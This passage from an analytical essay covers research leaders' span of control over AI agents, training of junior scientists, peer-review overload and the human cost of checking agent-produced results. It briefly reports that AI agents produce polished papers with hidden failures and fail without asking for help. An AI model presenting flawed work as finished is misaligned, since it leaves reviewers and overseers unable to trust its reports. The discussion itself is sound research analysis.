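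Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, had better records for a more unusual place. They used full staff lists from the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1966 and 2000, which cover 119 leaders and work out at about 14 members per laboratory. Larger laboratories published more papers, and postdocs accounted for most of them. For papers in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, which Conti and Liu treat as breakthroughs, the pattern was different:

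- Graduate students contributed as much as postdocs who had won their own fellowships.
- Postdocs without fellowships made no detectable difference.
- Technicians helped to produce breakthroughs but did not raise the total number of papers.

Fellowship holders may need less direction because they are more capable or bring more ideas of their own. They may also choose laboratories that were already about to do well, and the data cannot separate these explanations. Still, the laboratories could add experienced staff and get more papers without getting more breakthroughs. We should expect a similar result from adding AI agents if they supply only execution.

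In *Managing research quality*, Kenna and Berche model academic research groups and find that quality rises with group size up to a critical mass, then levels off because large groups tend to fragment. But fragmentation limits how many colleagues can work closely together, which may matter less for AI agents that all report to one person.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, suspects that some leaders have taken on more research than they can oversee. In June, NIH's *Request for Information* (2026) proposed a cap on how many research project grants one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a grant, may hold at once. UCSF's *NIH Seeks Input on Proposed Cap for Research Project Grants per Investigator* lists possible caps of two, three or four grants, which would free $1.3 billion to $3.5 billion for roughly 1,900 to 5,200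 more investigators. Cobb (2026), in *Washington Update*, reports NIH's estimate that 10.7% of investigators hold three or more such grants and 1.2% hold five or more.

Pool, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Size and characteristics of the biomedical research workforce*, counted everyone who worked on NIH grants in the 2009 fiscal year and found six positions on the average research project grant. Many positions were part-time, and the average across all NIH grants took less than five months of work a year. Three research grants would therefore employ the equivalent of about seven full-time people. If leaders do lose control at that size, one person can direct only a very small team.

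The evidence that leaders reach a limit on how many researchers they can direct is weak. Cook and colleagues describe an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former director at NIH, in which papers per laboratory peaked at about $750,000 of NIH funding a year and then declined. They point out that Berg gave no statistical evidence for the peak, and that the data might show only a weak relationship between funding and output. A cap on funding per laboratory could still be good policy, because Cook and colleagues' own figures suggest that it is better to pay for more leaders unless other members cost less than a fifth as much as a leader. That argument depends on how much leaders contribute themselves, and it would hold even if no leader had reached the limit.

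No one has measured h or z for research groups. According to the World Management Survey's *Management in Scientific Labs*, what is known about how laboratories organise their work comes largely from anecdotes, many about mismanagement by leaders with no managerial training. If the anecdotes are typical, some leaders could direct more people by managing better.

### Directing agents instead of trainees

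Much of what keeps human groups small does not apply to agents. A professor has to teach students, advise them on careers and find the money to pay them. Students and postdocs also leave after a few years, as Pacific Standard's *How We’re Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health* notes, so the professor has to keep training new ones. Raising money is slow too. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, by the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2008) in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that by 2007 researchers with NIH funding were submitting about two proposals for every award. Agents need a computing budget, but they don't need career advice. The average human group size of seven is therefore a poor guide to how many agents one person could direct.

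Speed, by contrast, reduces the number of agents one leader can direct. Ide and Talamàs cite an estimate that AI models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. An agent that finishes ten problems while a person finishes one also brings the leader ten times as many questions. In the example above, the span of 500 shrinks to 50 agents at ten times human speed, and to five at a hundred times. The leader still handles the same number of problems each month, so for agents, results per leader is a more useful measure than agents per leader.

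Agents also fail without asking for help, as the polished papers with hidden failures show, which violates the model's central assumption. The leader therefore has to review finished work as well as answer questions. If each apparently finished result takes a fraction c of the leader's time, the span becomes 1/(h(1 − z) + cz). The table keeps h at 0.1 and assumes agents work at human speed and take a month per problem.

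| Share of problems agents finish alone | Span with no checking | Span with about 1.5 hours of checking per result (c = 0.01) | Span with a day of checking per result (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 36 | 17 |
| 98% | 500 | 85 | 20 |
| 99.8% | 5,000 | 98 | 20 |

If nobody checks the results, the span grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last as the agents improve. However rarely the agents ask for help, the span can't exceed 100 if each result takes an hour and a half to check, or 20 if it takes a day. Once agents rarely get stuck, making them more capable hardly widens the span unless it also lets people check less. Gusev and Bernal Neira's months of unread results are an example of this limit.

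Human organisations widen a leader's span by adding layers, as when postdocs supervise students and bring only the hardest questions to the professor. In Ide and Talamàs's model, a firm never puts the same AI in both layers, because the supervising agent could not solve any problem that the working agent could not. However, a stronger, more expensive AI could supervise cheaper ones. If the cheaper agents solve 80% of problems and the supervisor solves 90% of the rest, only 2% reach a person, and the span rises from 50 to 500. The supervisor can reduce the person's checking in the same way only if the person accepts its verdict without repeating the work.

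### The supply of leaders

If each person can direct only so much research, the number of leaders matters a great deal. In American biomedicine, that number grows slowly. Yale researchers counted 41,357 principal investigators with NIH grants in 2016 and 52,137 in 2024, according to CIDRAP's *In 2025, the number of NIH-backed PIs and fellows declined*. That is growth of just under 3% a year, and the number fell to 50,043 in 2025. The price of AI capability falls far faster than the number of leaders grew, so premise 3 holds easily here.

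The slow growth reflects a shortage of money and posts more than a shortage of candidates. In 2025, NIH (2026) received applications for its main type of individual grant from 6,065 early-stage investigators and funded 1,144 of them. Another 7,639 applicants were new to such grants but past the early stage, and 761 of them succeeded. Nearly 12,000 newcomers therefore applied to lead a project and were turned down, which is about a quarter of the number of investigators NIH supports. In Britain, Cook and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.5% of people with science doctorates gain a permanent academic position.

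So a government that wanted more people to direct research could find many quickly. But even if NIH funded all those newcomers, the number of leaders would rise only once, by at most a quarter. Cook and colleagues also warn that appointing more leaders would probably lower their average quality.

The NIH budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after adjusting for inflation in research costs. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* reports that the number of research project grants and the number of principal investigators both rose. The average grant also grew by about 15%, from about $530,000 to $610,000 a year in constant prices. If research project grants kept the same share of the budget, these figures imply that the number of grants rose by over 40%.

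So the money created leaders, but it also created many more trainees. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of postdocs increased rapidly, especially among those born overseas. The Scientist's *Double research funding?* describes the natural response to the boom as training more scientists, expanding existing laboratories and building new ones. The available figures do not show whether the number of leaders or trainees increased faster, but they do show that the boom did not bring in younger leaders. People who won their first main NIH grant were 42.9 years old on average in 2005, up from 35.2 in 1970 and 37.3 in the mid-1980s.

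When the budget stopped growing, the number of investigators gradually fell until 2015. Many of the young people trained during the boom then competed for too few independent positions. Meanwhile, the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories had risen steadily, with no rapid acceleration after 1999. This is weak evidence about any limit, since new laboratories take years to become productive and the number of papers does not measure their importance. But it suggests that adding leaders and trainees together does not guarantee a surge in results.

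If cheap agents spare a leader from hiring several people for execution, each leader costs a funder much less. The same amount of new money could then pay for more leaders, if funders chose to spend it that way. But under Lucas's theory, if talent for direction varies greatly and funders can recognise it, they should give the best people more agents before giving less able people any.

### Where future leaders learn judgement

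In the longer run, the supply of leaders depends on training. Young researchers learn much of their judgement by doing routine work beside someone more experienced. A lot of that knowledge is tacit, meaning the expert cannot fully put it into words. Murray says in *Seeing real value from AI* that Catalini calls the loss of such routine work to AI a "missing junior loop".

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) shows that the damage can occur even if no junior jobs disappear. In Ide's model, novices acquire the skill of the expert they work with and later pass it on. Suppose a leading scientist has six students, and agents take over half of their work. The scientist may then take only three students. The other three train under weaker scientists, learn less, and later teach their own students less well. Output rises when the agents arrive, but the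 best methods spread more slowly afterwards, and growth can fall.

The students usually cannot pay for a place with the better scientist out of their future earnings, even if they would be willing to. No lender can verify or repossess tacit knowledge, and wages in the model cannot fall below zero. The students offer their labour in exchange instead, and agents reduce the value of that labour.

In the same model, automation can also have the opposite effect. If it cuts the time an expert needs to supervise each project, the expert can run more projects and take on more novices in total, so the best methods spread faster. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI fits a loss of places for novices better than a gain, perhaps because the technology has saved experts little time so far or because human attention is a hard limit. That evidence comes mainly from employment in occupations exposed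 to AI, where young workers have done relatively badly. It does not yet show whom those workers now learn from, and it concerns the wider economy rather than science.

Fellowships give science a partial remedy that Ide's novices lack. A student or postdoc with a fellowship does not have to earn a place by doing routine work cheaply, so a leader can still take them on when agents do that work. But the number of NIH fellowship recipients fell from 4,324 in 2021 to 3,705 in 2025, according to CIDRAP.

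AI might also speed up the training itself. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) reports Catalini's view that people can use AI as a "sandbox" for practice and might compress years of work experience into months. No trial supports this suggestion, but it is plausible for some skills. An AI could give a student a hundred analyses with known errors and immediately point out any the student missed. An ordinary apprenticeship might take years to provide as many examples. Learning to choose a good question is harder to speed up, because in many fields it takes years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

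Faster learning would also remove only part of the delay before people become leaders. *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function* (Conti and Liu, 2014) found that more recent trainees in MIT's biology department took longer to publish their first paper as lead author than earlier trainees did, and published fewer such papers. It relates this partly to the growing amount scientists have to know and partly to the lack of permanent positions. An AI tutor could help students learn the material faster, but they would still have to wait for a position.

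A failure to train new research leaders could have only a limited effect on research in the near future. If new leaders still win their first major grant at about 43, most students who begin a doctorate in 2027 will not win one until the mid-2040s. Until then, postdocs and unsuccessful applicants who already have years of experience can fill many of the gaps. Losing a generation of trainees would therefore limit research only if AI still needed human direction and review two decades from now.

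## Peer review when submissions outgrow reviewers

Scientific publishing already has the shortage of reviewers that the third premise predicts for research as a whole. Journals and conferences ask independent experts to judge papers before accepting them, but the number of papers is growing faster than experts' willingness to review them. The work is nearly always unpaid, and Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that much of it falls to graduate students, postdocs and junior professors. Because publishers count submissions, review invitations and rejections, peer review is the best-recorded case of review falling behind production.

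### How many reviews each reviewer owes

The load on each reviewer is a simple ratio:

reviews per reviewer = submissions × reviews per paper ÷ active reviewers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the largest conferences in computer science. Its 2026 meeting received nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track and had a program committee of over 28,000 people to review and select them (AAAI, 2026). If each paper got three reviews, each member would have to write about three.

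The actual load was lighter. AAAI first removed about 6,000 papers that broke its submission rules. *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* (Jenkins and Taylor, 2026) reports that every paper under review received at least two human reviews, and that only papers promoted to a second phase were guaranteed a third. These figures work out to roughly two reviews per member.

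If submissions rose tenfold and the committee stayed the same size, each member's load would rise from about three reviews to about 31. A review takes around six hours, according to surveys used in *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021), so each member would spend about 186 hours on the conference, or more than four and a half weeks of full-time work. A dedicated reviewer could just about manage that. A hundredfold rise would take up nearly the whole working year.

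AAAI reviewed nearly twice as many papers in 2026 as in 2025, but it nearly tripled its reviewing committee, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. It could expand the committee this much because the papers had over 75,000 different authors, about 2.6 per paper, and AAAI expected every author to join the reviewer pool, subject to vetting for research experience.

Suppose 37% of authors review, which would produce a committee the size of AAAI's. If papers and authors both double in number, so do reviewers. Each reviewer still has about three reviews to write, however large the conference becomes.

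Agents break this link between papers and reviewers. A researcher who uses them to write ten papers instead of one adds nine papers but no reviewers. The number of different authors per paper falls from 2.6 to 0.26, and the load rises from three reviews to 31. When human science grows, reviewing capacity at least partly keeps up, although new authors are often inexperienced reviewers. Growth in research by agents adds no human reviewing capacity unless researchers use the time they save to review.

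A conference has a fixed date, so when reviewers run short it has to give each one more work, settle for fewer or shallower reviews, or turn papers away. A journal can also let papers wait, but its backlog grows for as long as papers arrive faster than it can review them. A journal that can review 100 papers a month but receives 120 will add 240 papers to its backlog in a year, which is more than two months' work.

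### The strain before AI

Editors were short of reviewers long before language models could write papers. *Peer Review at Capacity* (Moreno, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hanson and colleagues that found about 47% more articles in major databases in 2022 than in 2016. The number grew by 6.6% a year, compared with a long-run average of about 4%.

Aczel and colleagues estimated that reviewers wrote 21.8 million reviews in 2020 and spent over 130 million hours on them. They started from 4.7 million published articles and assumed that journals had rejected another 3.8 million manuscripts after review, with three reviews for each accepted manuscript and two for each rejected one. The estimate is rough because the acceptance rates are partly guesswork and the hours are self-reported.

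On these figures, each published article takes about 28 hours of reviewing, which is roughly what the average reviewer now does in a year (4.73 reviews). Aczel and colleagues see reviewing as an example of the Baumol effect.

However, twenty-eight hours is less than 2% of a working year, so reviewers as a group had not run out of time. Moreno cites a 2016 study of biomedicine in which total reviewing capacity could exceed demand under several assumptions, but 20% of researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. In biomedicine at least, the shortage had more to do with who was willing to review and whom editors asked than with how many people were qualified.

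Researchers' willingness to review has been falling for at least two decades. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites a study of six journals in ecology and evolution, where the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) summarises more recent figures from ScholarOne, a system that many journals use to handle manuscripts. Since 2018 the pool of reviewers has grown by 54% and the number of invitations has more than doubled, but the share that reviewers accept has fallen from 43% to 22%.

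These figures imply that if invitations only slightly more than doubled, reviewers accepted about as many as before, even though the pool had grown by half. Silverchair, the company that runs ScholarOne, partly blames how editors look for reviewers, because the search methods they use most have the lowest acceptance rates. Editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review. For every 100 invitations, they wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer. An editor who sent invitations one at a time would therefore lose about 18 days per review.

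### Growth since language models

Submissions have since grown several times as fast as the literature used to. Achim collects submission figures from the large publishers. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (2026) reports figures for CHI, a conference on how people use computers. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) covers the management journal *Organization Science* and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) covers arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed.

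| Destination | Period | Total growth in submissions | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals | 2024 to 2025 | about 20% | about 20% |
| Springer Nature journals | 2024 to 2025 | over 30% | over 30% |
| *Organization Science* | 2022–23 to 2024–25 | 42% | 19% |
| NeurIPS | 2023 to 2025 | 75% | 32% |
| CHI | 2023 to 2026 | 112% | 28% |
| arXiv (September only) | 2024 to 2026 | 96% | 40% |

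The growth also seems to be accelerating. Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then two more years to reach 40,363. The monthly average in 2025 was below 24,000, so most of the second doubling happened within the past year. Hansen (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports a similar change at ScholarOne, where submissions rose 7% in 2025 but were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

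Some of the growth in journal submissions comes from manuscripts that other journals have rejected. Aczel and colleagues estimate that authors submit the average manuscript to two journals before one accepts it. Resubmission matters less for arXiv, which hosts papers rather than choosing between them. Boboris also reports that submissions per author are rising sharply at repositories, which is what we would expect from the ratio above if AI is producing more papers without producing more researchers.

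AI's effect on one researcher's output is harder to measure. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that a detector flagged as AI-assisted, then compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social sciences).

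Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in this method. An author is more likely to have a paper flagged in a month when they post many. The month before the first flag has no flagged papers, so it tends to be a month with few papers. Output then appears to rise after "adoption" even if AI has no effect. Renault and colleagues tested this by flagging abstracts that contained an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper" instead of signs of AI, and the apparent rise was as large as with the real detector.

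Kusumegi and colleagues accepted that the problem was real but denied that it explained everything. Their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), used methods that the timing rule could not distort. A conservative comparison still showed a rise of about 7%. A simple comparison of early 2022 with early 2024 showed a rise of 17% to 25%, but it had no control group. They do not claim that AI caused any of these increases.

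A gain of 7% to 25% is a better estimate than the original figures, but it applies only to authors who used the chatbots of 2023 and early 2024, mostly for help with writing. Agents that can carry out a whole project arrived later, so the arXiv totals for 2026 are better evidence of how agents affect the volume of papers. However, the totals don't show how much of the growth is due to AI.

### More papers and more knowledge

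A shortage of reviewers limits the growth of knowledge only if papers worth reading go unread. So far, many of the additional papers seem to contribute little to science. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-generated papers account for nearly all of the 42% increase in submissions, and the journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that editors reject the vast majority of AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers. Submissions also became much harder to read between 2021 and 2026, as measured by a standard readability formula.

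Gartenberg and colleagues blame universities' incentives as well as AI. Many business schools judge researchers by how many papers they publish in journals on a fixed list that the University of Texas at Dallas launched in 2005. AI writing increased more at schools whose publishing had shifted in response to that list. These schools may differ in other ways, but the finding fits the view that people use AI to produce more of whatever their employers count.

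Readability is a poor measure of research quality, and editors may reject a sound study because its prose seems artificial. The record of one management journal also doesn't apply to every field. The AI-written solutions to open problems in mathematics are new knowledge, and the delay in reading them is a loss to the field.

Achim theorizes that making papers easier to produce could reduce the amount of established knowledge in science. In the model, researchers know how good their own projects are, but the editor sees only a paper's scope, roughly how much it attempts. Broad projects used to take so much work that weaker researchers rarely imitated stronger ones, so scope helped the editor decide which papers deserved close review. As papers become easier to produce, imitation becomes easier too. The editor can respond by demanding even broader papers, but reviewers then have more to check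 in each one.

In the model, once papers are easy enough to produce, making them even easier to produce does not increase the knowledge that reviewers establish, even under the best editorial policy, and may reduce it. Reviewers volunteer according to how much they expect their time to contribute to science, so they may also withdraw, which makes the loss worse. If the editor could observe quality directly, easier production would never reduce either reviewing or knowledge. The damage in the model therefore comes from losing a way to tell good papers from bad ones, rather than from the number of papers.

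Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors who can no longer rely on the writing to judge a paper may fall back on the author's reputation or university, which would hurt unknown researchers with good results.

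*Organization Science*'s editors, however, could still identify most weak AI-written papers quickly, at least until early 2026. Achim's model doesn't estimate when they will no longer be able to. Identifying these papers will become harder as AI writes better, unless editors find an easy way to judge the research itself.

Journals have also begun to refuse papers because they lack reviewers, rather than because of the papers' quality. Turner (2026), in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, reproduces a letter in which a journal declined to consider a bioinformatics manuscript because its "current reviewing capacity has not been able to keep pace" with submissions. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for another journal in the previous six months, more than five times the average reviewer's rate, and was turning down more requests than ever. One letter does not show how common such refusals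 are.

### Rationing reviewers' time

#### Caps on submissions

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. According to Avasthi (2026), submitters may also have only three active submissions at a time, and rejected papers count towards the total. Volunteer moderators check whether papers are suitable for arXiv, a much lighter task than peer review, but September's submissions still generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

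The preprint server's author cap rations moderators' time but doesn't increase it. In the cap's first month, submissions rose by another 4%, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, and one month is too short to judge its effect.

The limit will probably have only a weak effect, though. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the members of a large collaboration can take turns. Even if nobody did this, about 21,000 people submitting two papers each would match October's total. Such a cap can stop a few people from submitting dozens of papers, but it can't stop many people from each submitting one or two more.

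Avasthi objects that arXiv now limits how much science enters the record each month to what human bandwidth allows. The cap applies only to arXiv, and people can publish elsewhere. But if other repositories and journals copied it, the shortage of human attention would become a formal limit on research, regardless of the quality of the excluded work.

Since July, arXiv has also threatened to suspend authors for a year if their papers contain unchecked AI output, such as references to nonexistent papers (CERN Courier, 2026). This punishes carelessness instead of volume, so it should do less harm to good work, but it will catch fewer papers as AI makes fewer obvious mistakes.

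#### Limits on grant applications

Funders can enforce a cap on submissions more easily than journals can. NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each principal investigator, and it has separately proposed a cap on how many grants each can hold. In Texas A&M's *Researchers propose two-tier system for AI-era peer review* (2026), the public health researcher Meg Patterson explains that a funder can count its own applications, while thousands of journals cannot track one another's submissions.

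The limit rations review, but Patterson gives no figures for its effect. It is also high enough that the roughly 50,000 investigators NIH supported in 2025 could still submit 300,000 applications a year in total. Like arXiv's cap, it is better at stopping extreme cases than at preventing a general rise in submissions.

#### Submission fees

A fee makes authors think about whether a paper deserves a reviewer's time. In a simple version of Achim's model with two kinds of researcher, fees that depend on a paper's scope can restore the result an editor with full information would achieve, if production costs are low enough. Achim also cites a model by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi in which well-chosen fees prevent the losses from an AI-driven rise in submissions. Both results are theoretical, and nobody has yet measured whether fees would stop a flood of papers by agents.

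Based on Aczel and colleagues' figures, a submission fee that covered reviewers' time would be about $580. They value an American reviewer's time at $69 an hour, or about $415 a review, and under their assumptions the average submission receives 1.4 reviews, counting papers rejected early. A fee that large would discourage anyone from submitting hundreds of speculative papers, but it would also exclude many researchers without grants. Fees add capacity only if journals spend the money on reviewing.

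#### Early rejection

Desk rejection, in which editors reject a paper before it reaches reviewers, is the one form of rationing with good data on its use. Hansen reports that ScholarOne journals now desk-reject 2.49 manuscripts for each one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. If the number rejected after review stayed at about 0.83 for each acceptance, the level Aczel and colleagues assume, journals could handle 23% more submissions per accepted paper without adding to reviewers' work.

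Early rejection can absorb about a year's growth in submissions at current rates. But it moves part of the work to editors, whose time is also limited, and Gartenberg and colleagues write of their own editors that "the humans are getting tired". Many rejected papers also go to another journal, where a second editor has to screen them. The ScholarOne figures cannot show how many good papers editors reject by mistake, which is the main thing to know before relying more heavily on early rejection.

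### Adding reviewing capacity

Requiring authors to review has the best record. The AI conference AAAI, which expects this of its authors, added committee members faster than papers. The requirement works less well if each person writes more papers, unless people who submit more must also review more. It also cannot guarantee that authors do the reviewing themselves. Organisers of another AI conference, ICML 2026, rejected 497 papers because reviewers had used AI after agreeing not to, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

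Payment could persuade people to review more. Achim cites experiments from 2013 and 2014 in which reviewers responded to money and to social incentives, though these involved individual journals or small groups rather than a whole field. Reviewers now spend so little time on reviews that they could complete about seven times as many if each spent a tenth of a 2,000-hour year on them. They could find that time more easily if agents took over much of their other work. But if submissions everywhere doubled every two years, as they recently have at arXiv, they would outgrow even a sevenfold increase in reviews in less than six years.

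Journals could also save reviewers' time by sharing reports on rejected manuscripts. When an author takes a rejected manuscript to another journal, the new reviewers usually start again without seeing the earlier reports. Aczel and colleagues estimate that passing reports on could save about 28 million hours a year, roughly a fifth of all reviewing time, if it spared one review per published article. Some publishers already share reviews among their own journals, and Moreno wants reports to follow a manuscript from one journal to the next, with the consent of author and reviewer. This would be a one-time reduction in the yearly workload.

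Maddock and Patterson propose a two-tier system in which AI would review simpler studies, such as one-time surveys, and people would review complex ones, such as experiments. People would also audit a random sample of the AI-reviewed papers, and journals would use any discrepancies to recalibrate the system. No journal has reported results from this design.

If half of all papers went to the AI tier and people audited 5% of those, the amount of human reviewing would fall by just under half. If submissions then doubled and the extra papers were split the same way, that reduction would be cancelled. Human review would keep up for longer if most of the extra papers were simple studies, and Patterson suggests that much of the formulaic AI-written work is already of this kind.

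Sorting papers by study design doesn't reliably separate them by importance, because a simple survey can influence health policy while an elaborate experiment may interest only a few specialists. Journals could instead reserve human reviewers for papers whose errors would do the most harm. In either case, the AI tier adds review capacity only to the extent that readers can rely on its verdicts. Otherwise, journals would be publishing papers that are effectively unreviewed.

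## What it costs people to check AI research

The *checking time* of a result is the human time it takes to decide whether anyone can rely on it. Someone who spends 2,000 hours a year on review can check about 330 results at six hours each, the usual time for a journal review, but only about 80 at three days each. If the number of reviewers stays the same, longer checking times reduce the amount of usable research, just as losing reviewers would.

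Six hours is probably too low an estimate for work by agents, because journal reviewers read papers that the authors have already checked. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that producing a result used to require understanding it, so nobody could put their name to more work than they understood. With agents, a researcher can submit a paper that no person has looked at, and the reviewer then has to do the author's checking as well.

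### Production gets cheaper but checking does not

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy in which every task has two costs. The cost of having an agent do the task falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

The cost of verifying the agent's work depends on experts:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors come to light ÷ expert's experience

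Doubling computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of verifying the result. Experienced people verify faster because they can often foresee how a piece of work will turn out, but they also charge more. If one expert has 50% more experience than another and earns twice as much, their check takes less time but costs a third more.

Agents take over a task when they can do it for less than a person's wage. People check the work only if checking costs less than the user is willing to spend on it. These two conditions give four possibilities:

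| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents are cheaper than people** | Agents do the work and people check it | Agents do the work and nobody checks it |
| **People are cheaper than agents** | People do the work and others can check it | People do the work and others take it on trust |

AI agents can quickly write a sorting algorithm, and anyone can test it in seconds. They can also quickly predict which cancer drugs will prolong life, but checking those predictions may take years.

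Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. They expect it to widen as computing power grows. They recognise that the gap is an imperfect measure because the two shares may cover different tasks. For example, if agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 60%, the gap is zero. But if people can afford to check only half of the agents' tasks, agents do 30% of all tasks unchecked.

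People may use unchecked work because they weigh the effort of checking only against what they themselves would lose from an error. A laboratory that publishes an unchecked result gets the credit, while other laboratories may waste months building on it. In the model, the damage equals the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the share nobody verifies and by the share that departs from what people wanted.

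Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, people check 500, and a tenth of the rest are wrong in ways that nobody notices. Users then rely on 50 bad results. If agents produce 10,000 results and people still check only 500, users rely on 950 bad ones, so undetected errors rise nineteenfold while output rises tenfold. Producing the bad results also uses up money and computing power, and they look like real output, so measured output could grow rapidly while people got less and less that was useful. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Hollow Economy". To prevent it, they recommend building tools that reveal faults sooner and making users liable for the harm their agents cause, so that users spend more on checking.

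All this is theoretical. The paths in the diagrams come from illustrative values, not measurements, and two features of the model may make human checking look scarcer than it is.

In the model, a check such as a software test counts as execution once a machine can perform it, so the checking that remains needs people by definition. How much remains is an empirical question, and the amount may shrink quickly. Catalini and colleagues themselves argue that experts' corrections become training data, which helps agents take over the experts' work.

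The model also includes waiting time in the cost of verification. By that measure, a drug effect that takes three years to appear costs about a thousand times as much to verify as one that appears in a day, even if someone can read either result in an hour. Catalini and colleagues justify this by noting that somebody is liable for an error until it is found. That liability is a good reason for an investor to be cautious, but waiting doesn't make reviewers scarce, because one reviewer can wait for a hundred trials at once.

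### The agent-swarm experiment

Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation at Purdue University, provide some of the missing numbers. They gave groups of agents a scope, a collection of papers, software and full access to one computer. Some scopes covered an entire field, such as mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers). The narrowest covered one family of optimisation algorithms for quantum computers.

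Gusev and Bernal Neira prompted their agents to make substantial, original and correct contributions. A fresh agent with no memory of the work had to review every result, and the agents had to correct any fault the reviewer found. They also had to keep negative results and small findings. They were to treat a publishable result as a milestone and continue working. In later prompts, the two asked the agents to write papers, with five fresh reviewers at every stage, and to prove in Lean whatever the agents thought worth proving. Gusev and Bernal Neira supplied no scientific ideas and made no scientific corrections.

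Most runs used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running one company's model checked work done by agents running the other's. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 a month for four $200 subscriptions, two from each company. They estimate that the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices.

In a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation and physical science, and proposed 8 experimental programmes in catalysis. Of the 45 papers, 22 are complete drafts, 9 share one long summary document, and 14 exist only as notes. Excluding the notes, the documents total 1,699 pages. A few make large claims, such as disproving a published conjecture, but most describe the small advances typical of ordinary research.

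Gusev and Bernal Neira assume that each of the 53 items would take three working days to check for correctness, novelty and usefulness. One person would then need about 160 working days, or more than seven months. Aczel and colleagues put an American reviewer's time at $69 an hour, which allows the cost of this checking to be compared with the cost of production.

| | Total | Per item |
|---|---|---|
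| Producing the work, at one month's subscription price | $800 | $15 |
| Producing the work, at pay-per-use prices | over $15,000 | over $280 |
| Reviewing the work, at three days per item | about $88,000 | about $1,660 |

Even at pay-per-use prices, review costs nearly six times as much as production. If the price of AI fell fivefold and reviewers' time cost the same, review would cost nearly thirty times as much as production. Reviewing the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would take one person more than eight years, at three days each.

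The three days are an assumption, and Gusev and Bernal Neira think the true figure is more likely to be higher, because three days is short for a careful check of a full paper. But if each item took six hours, the time a journal reviewer takes, one person could check all 53 in 40 days. Many items might take less than six hours, because an expert can reject a paper as soon as they find that its main result is wrong or already known.

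No one knows how much of the output is worth keeping, either. Gusev and Bernal Neira think most of it is solid, but they call this a judgement, not a measurement. They have not yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the claims in the drafts. Apart from catalysis, they chose only theoretical fields, and they stayed close to their own work and that of colleagues. Their experiment is good evidence that two people can quickly acquire more results than they can read, but weaker evidence about what a whole field with many more reviewers would face.

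In a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, 46% of the respondents whose work AI speeds up said they use over a quarter of the time they gain to check what it produces. Checking therefore takes a substantial part of the time saved for many of them, but this does not show that it cancels the gain. A scientist who saves ten hours and spends three of them checking still gains seven. The survey covers the use of AI as an assistant. People who let agents run whole projects could have much more to check for each hour of their own work.

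### How many candidates people have to read

The cost of checking one candidate matters less than the cost of finding one worth keeping:

checking cost per useful result = time per candidate ÷ share of candidates that are useful

If each check takes an hour, people spend an average of two hours per useful result when half the candidates are useful, and fifty hours when one in fifty is. Making agents more selective can therefore save as much human time as making each check faster.

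The best figures on selection come from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025, they ran a Google DeepMind agent called Aletheia on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers and flagged 212 as potentially correct. Human graders found 12 of them ambiguous and reached a verdict on the other 200:

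- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
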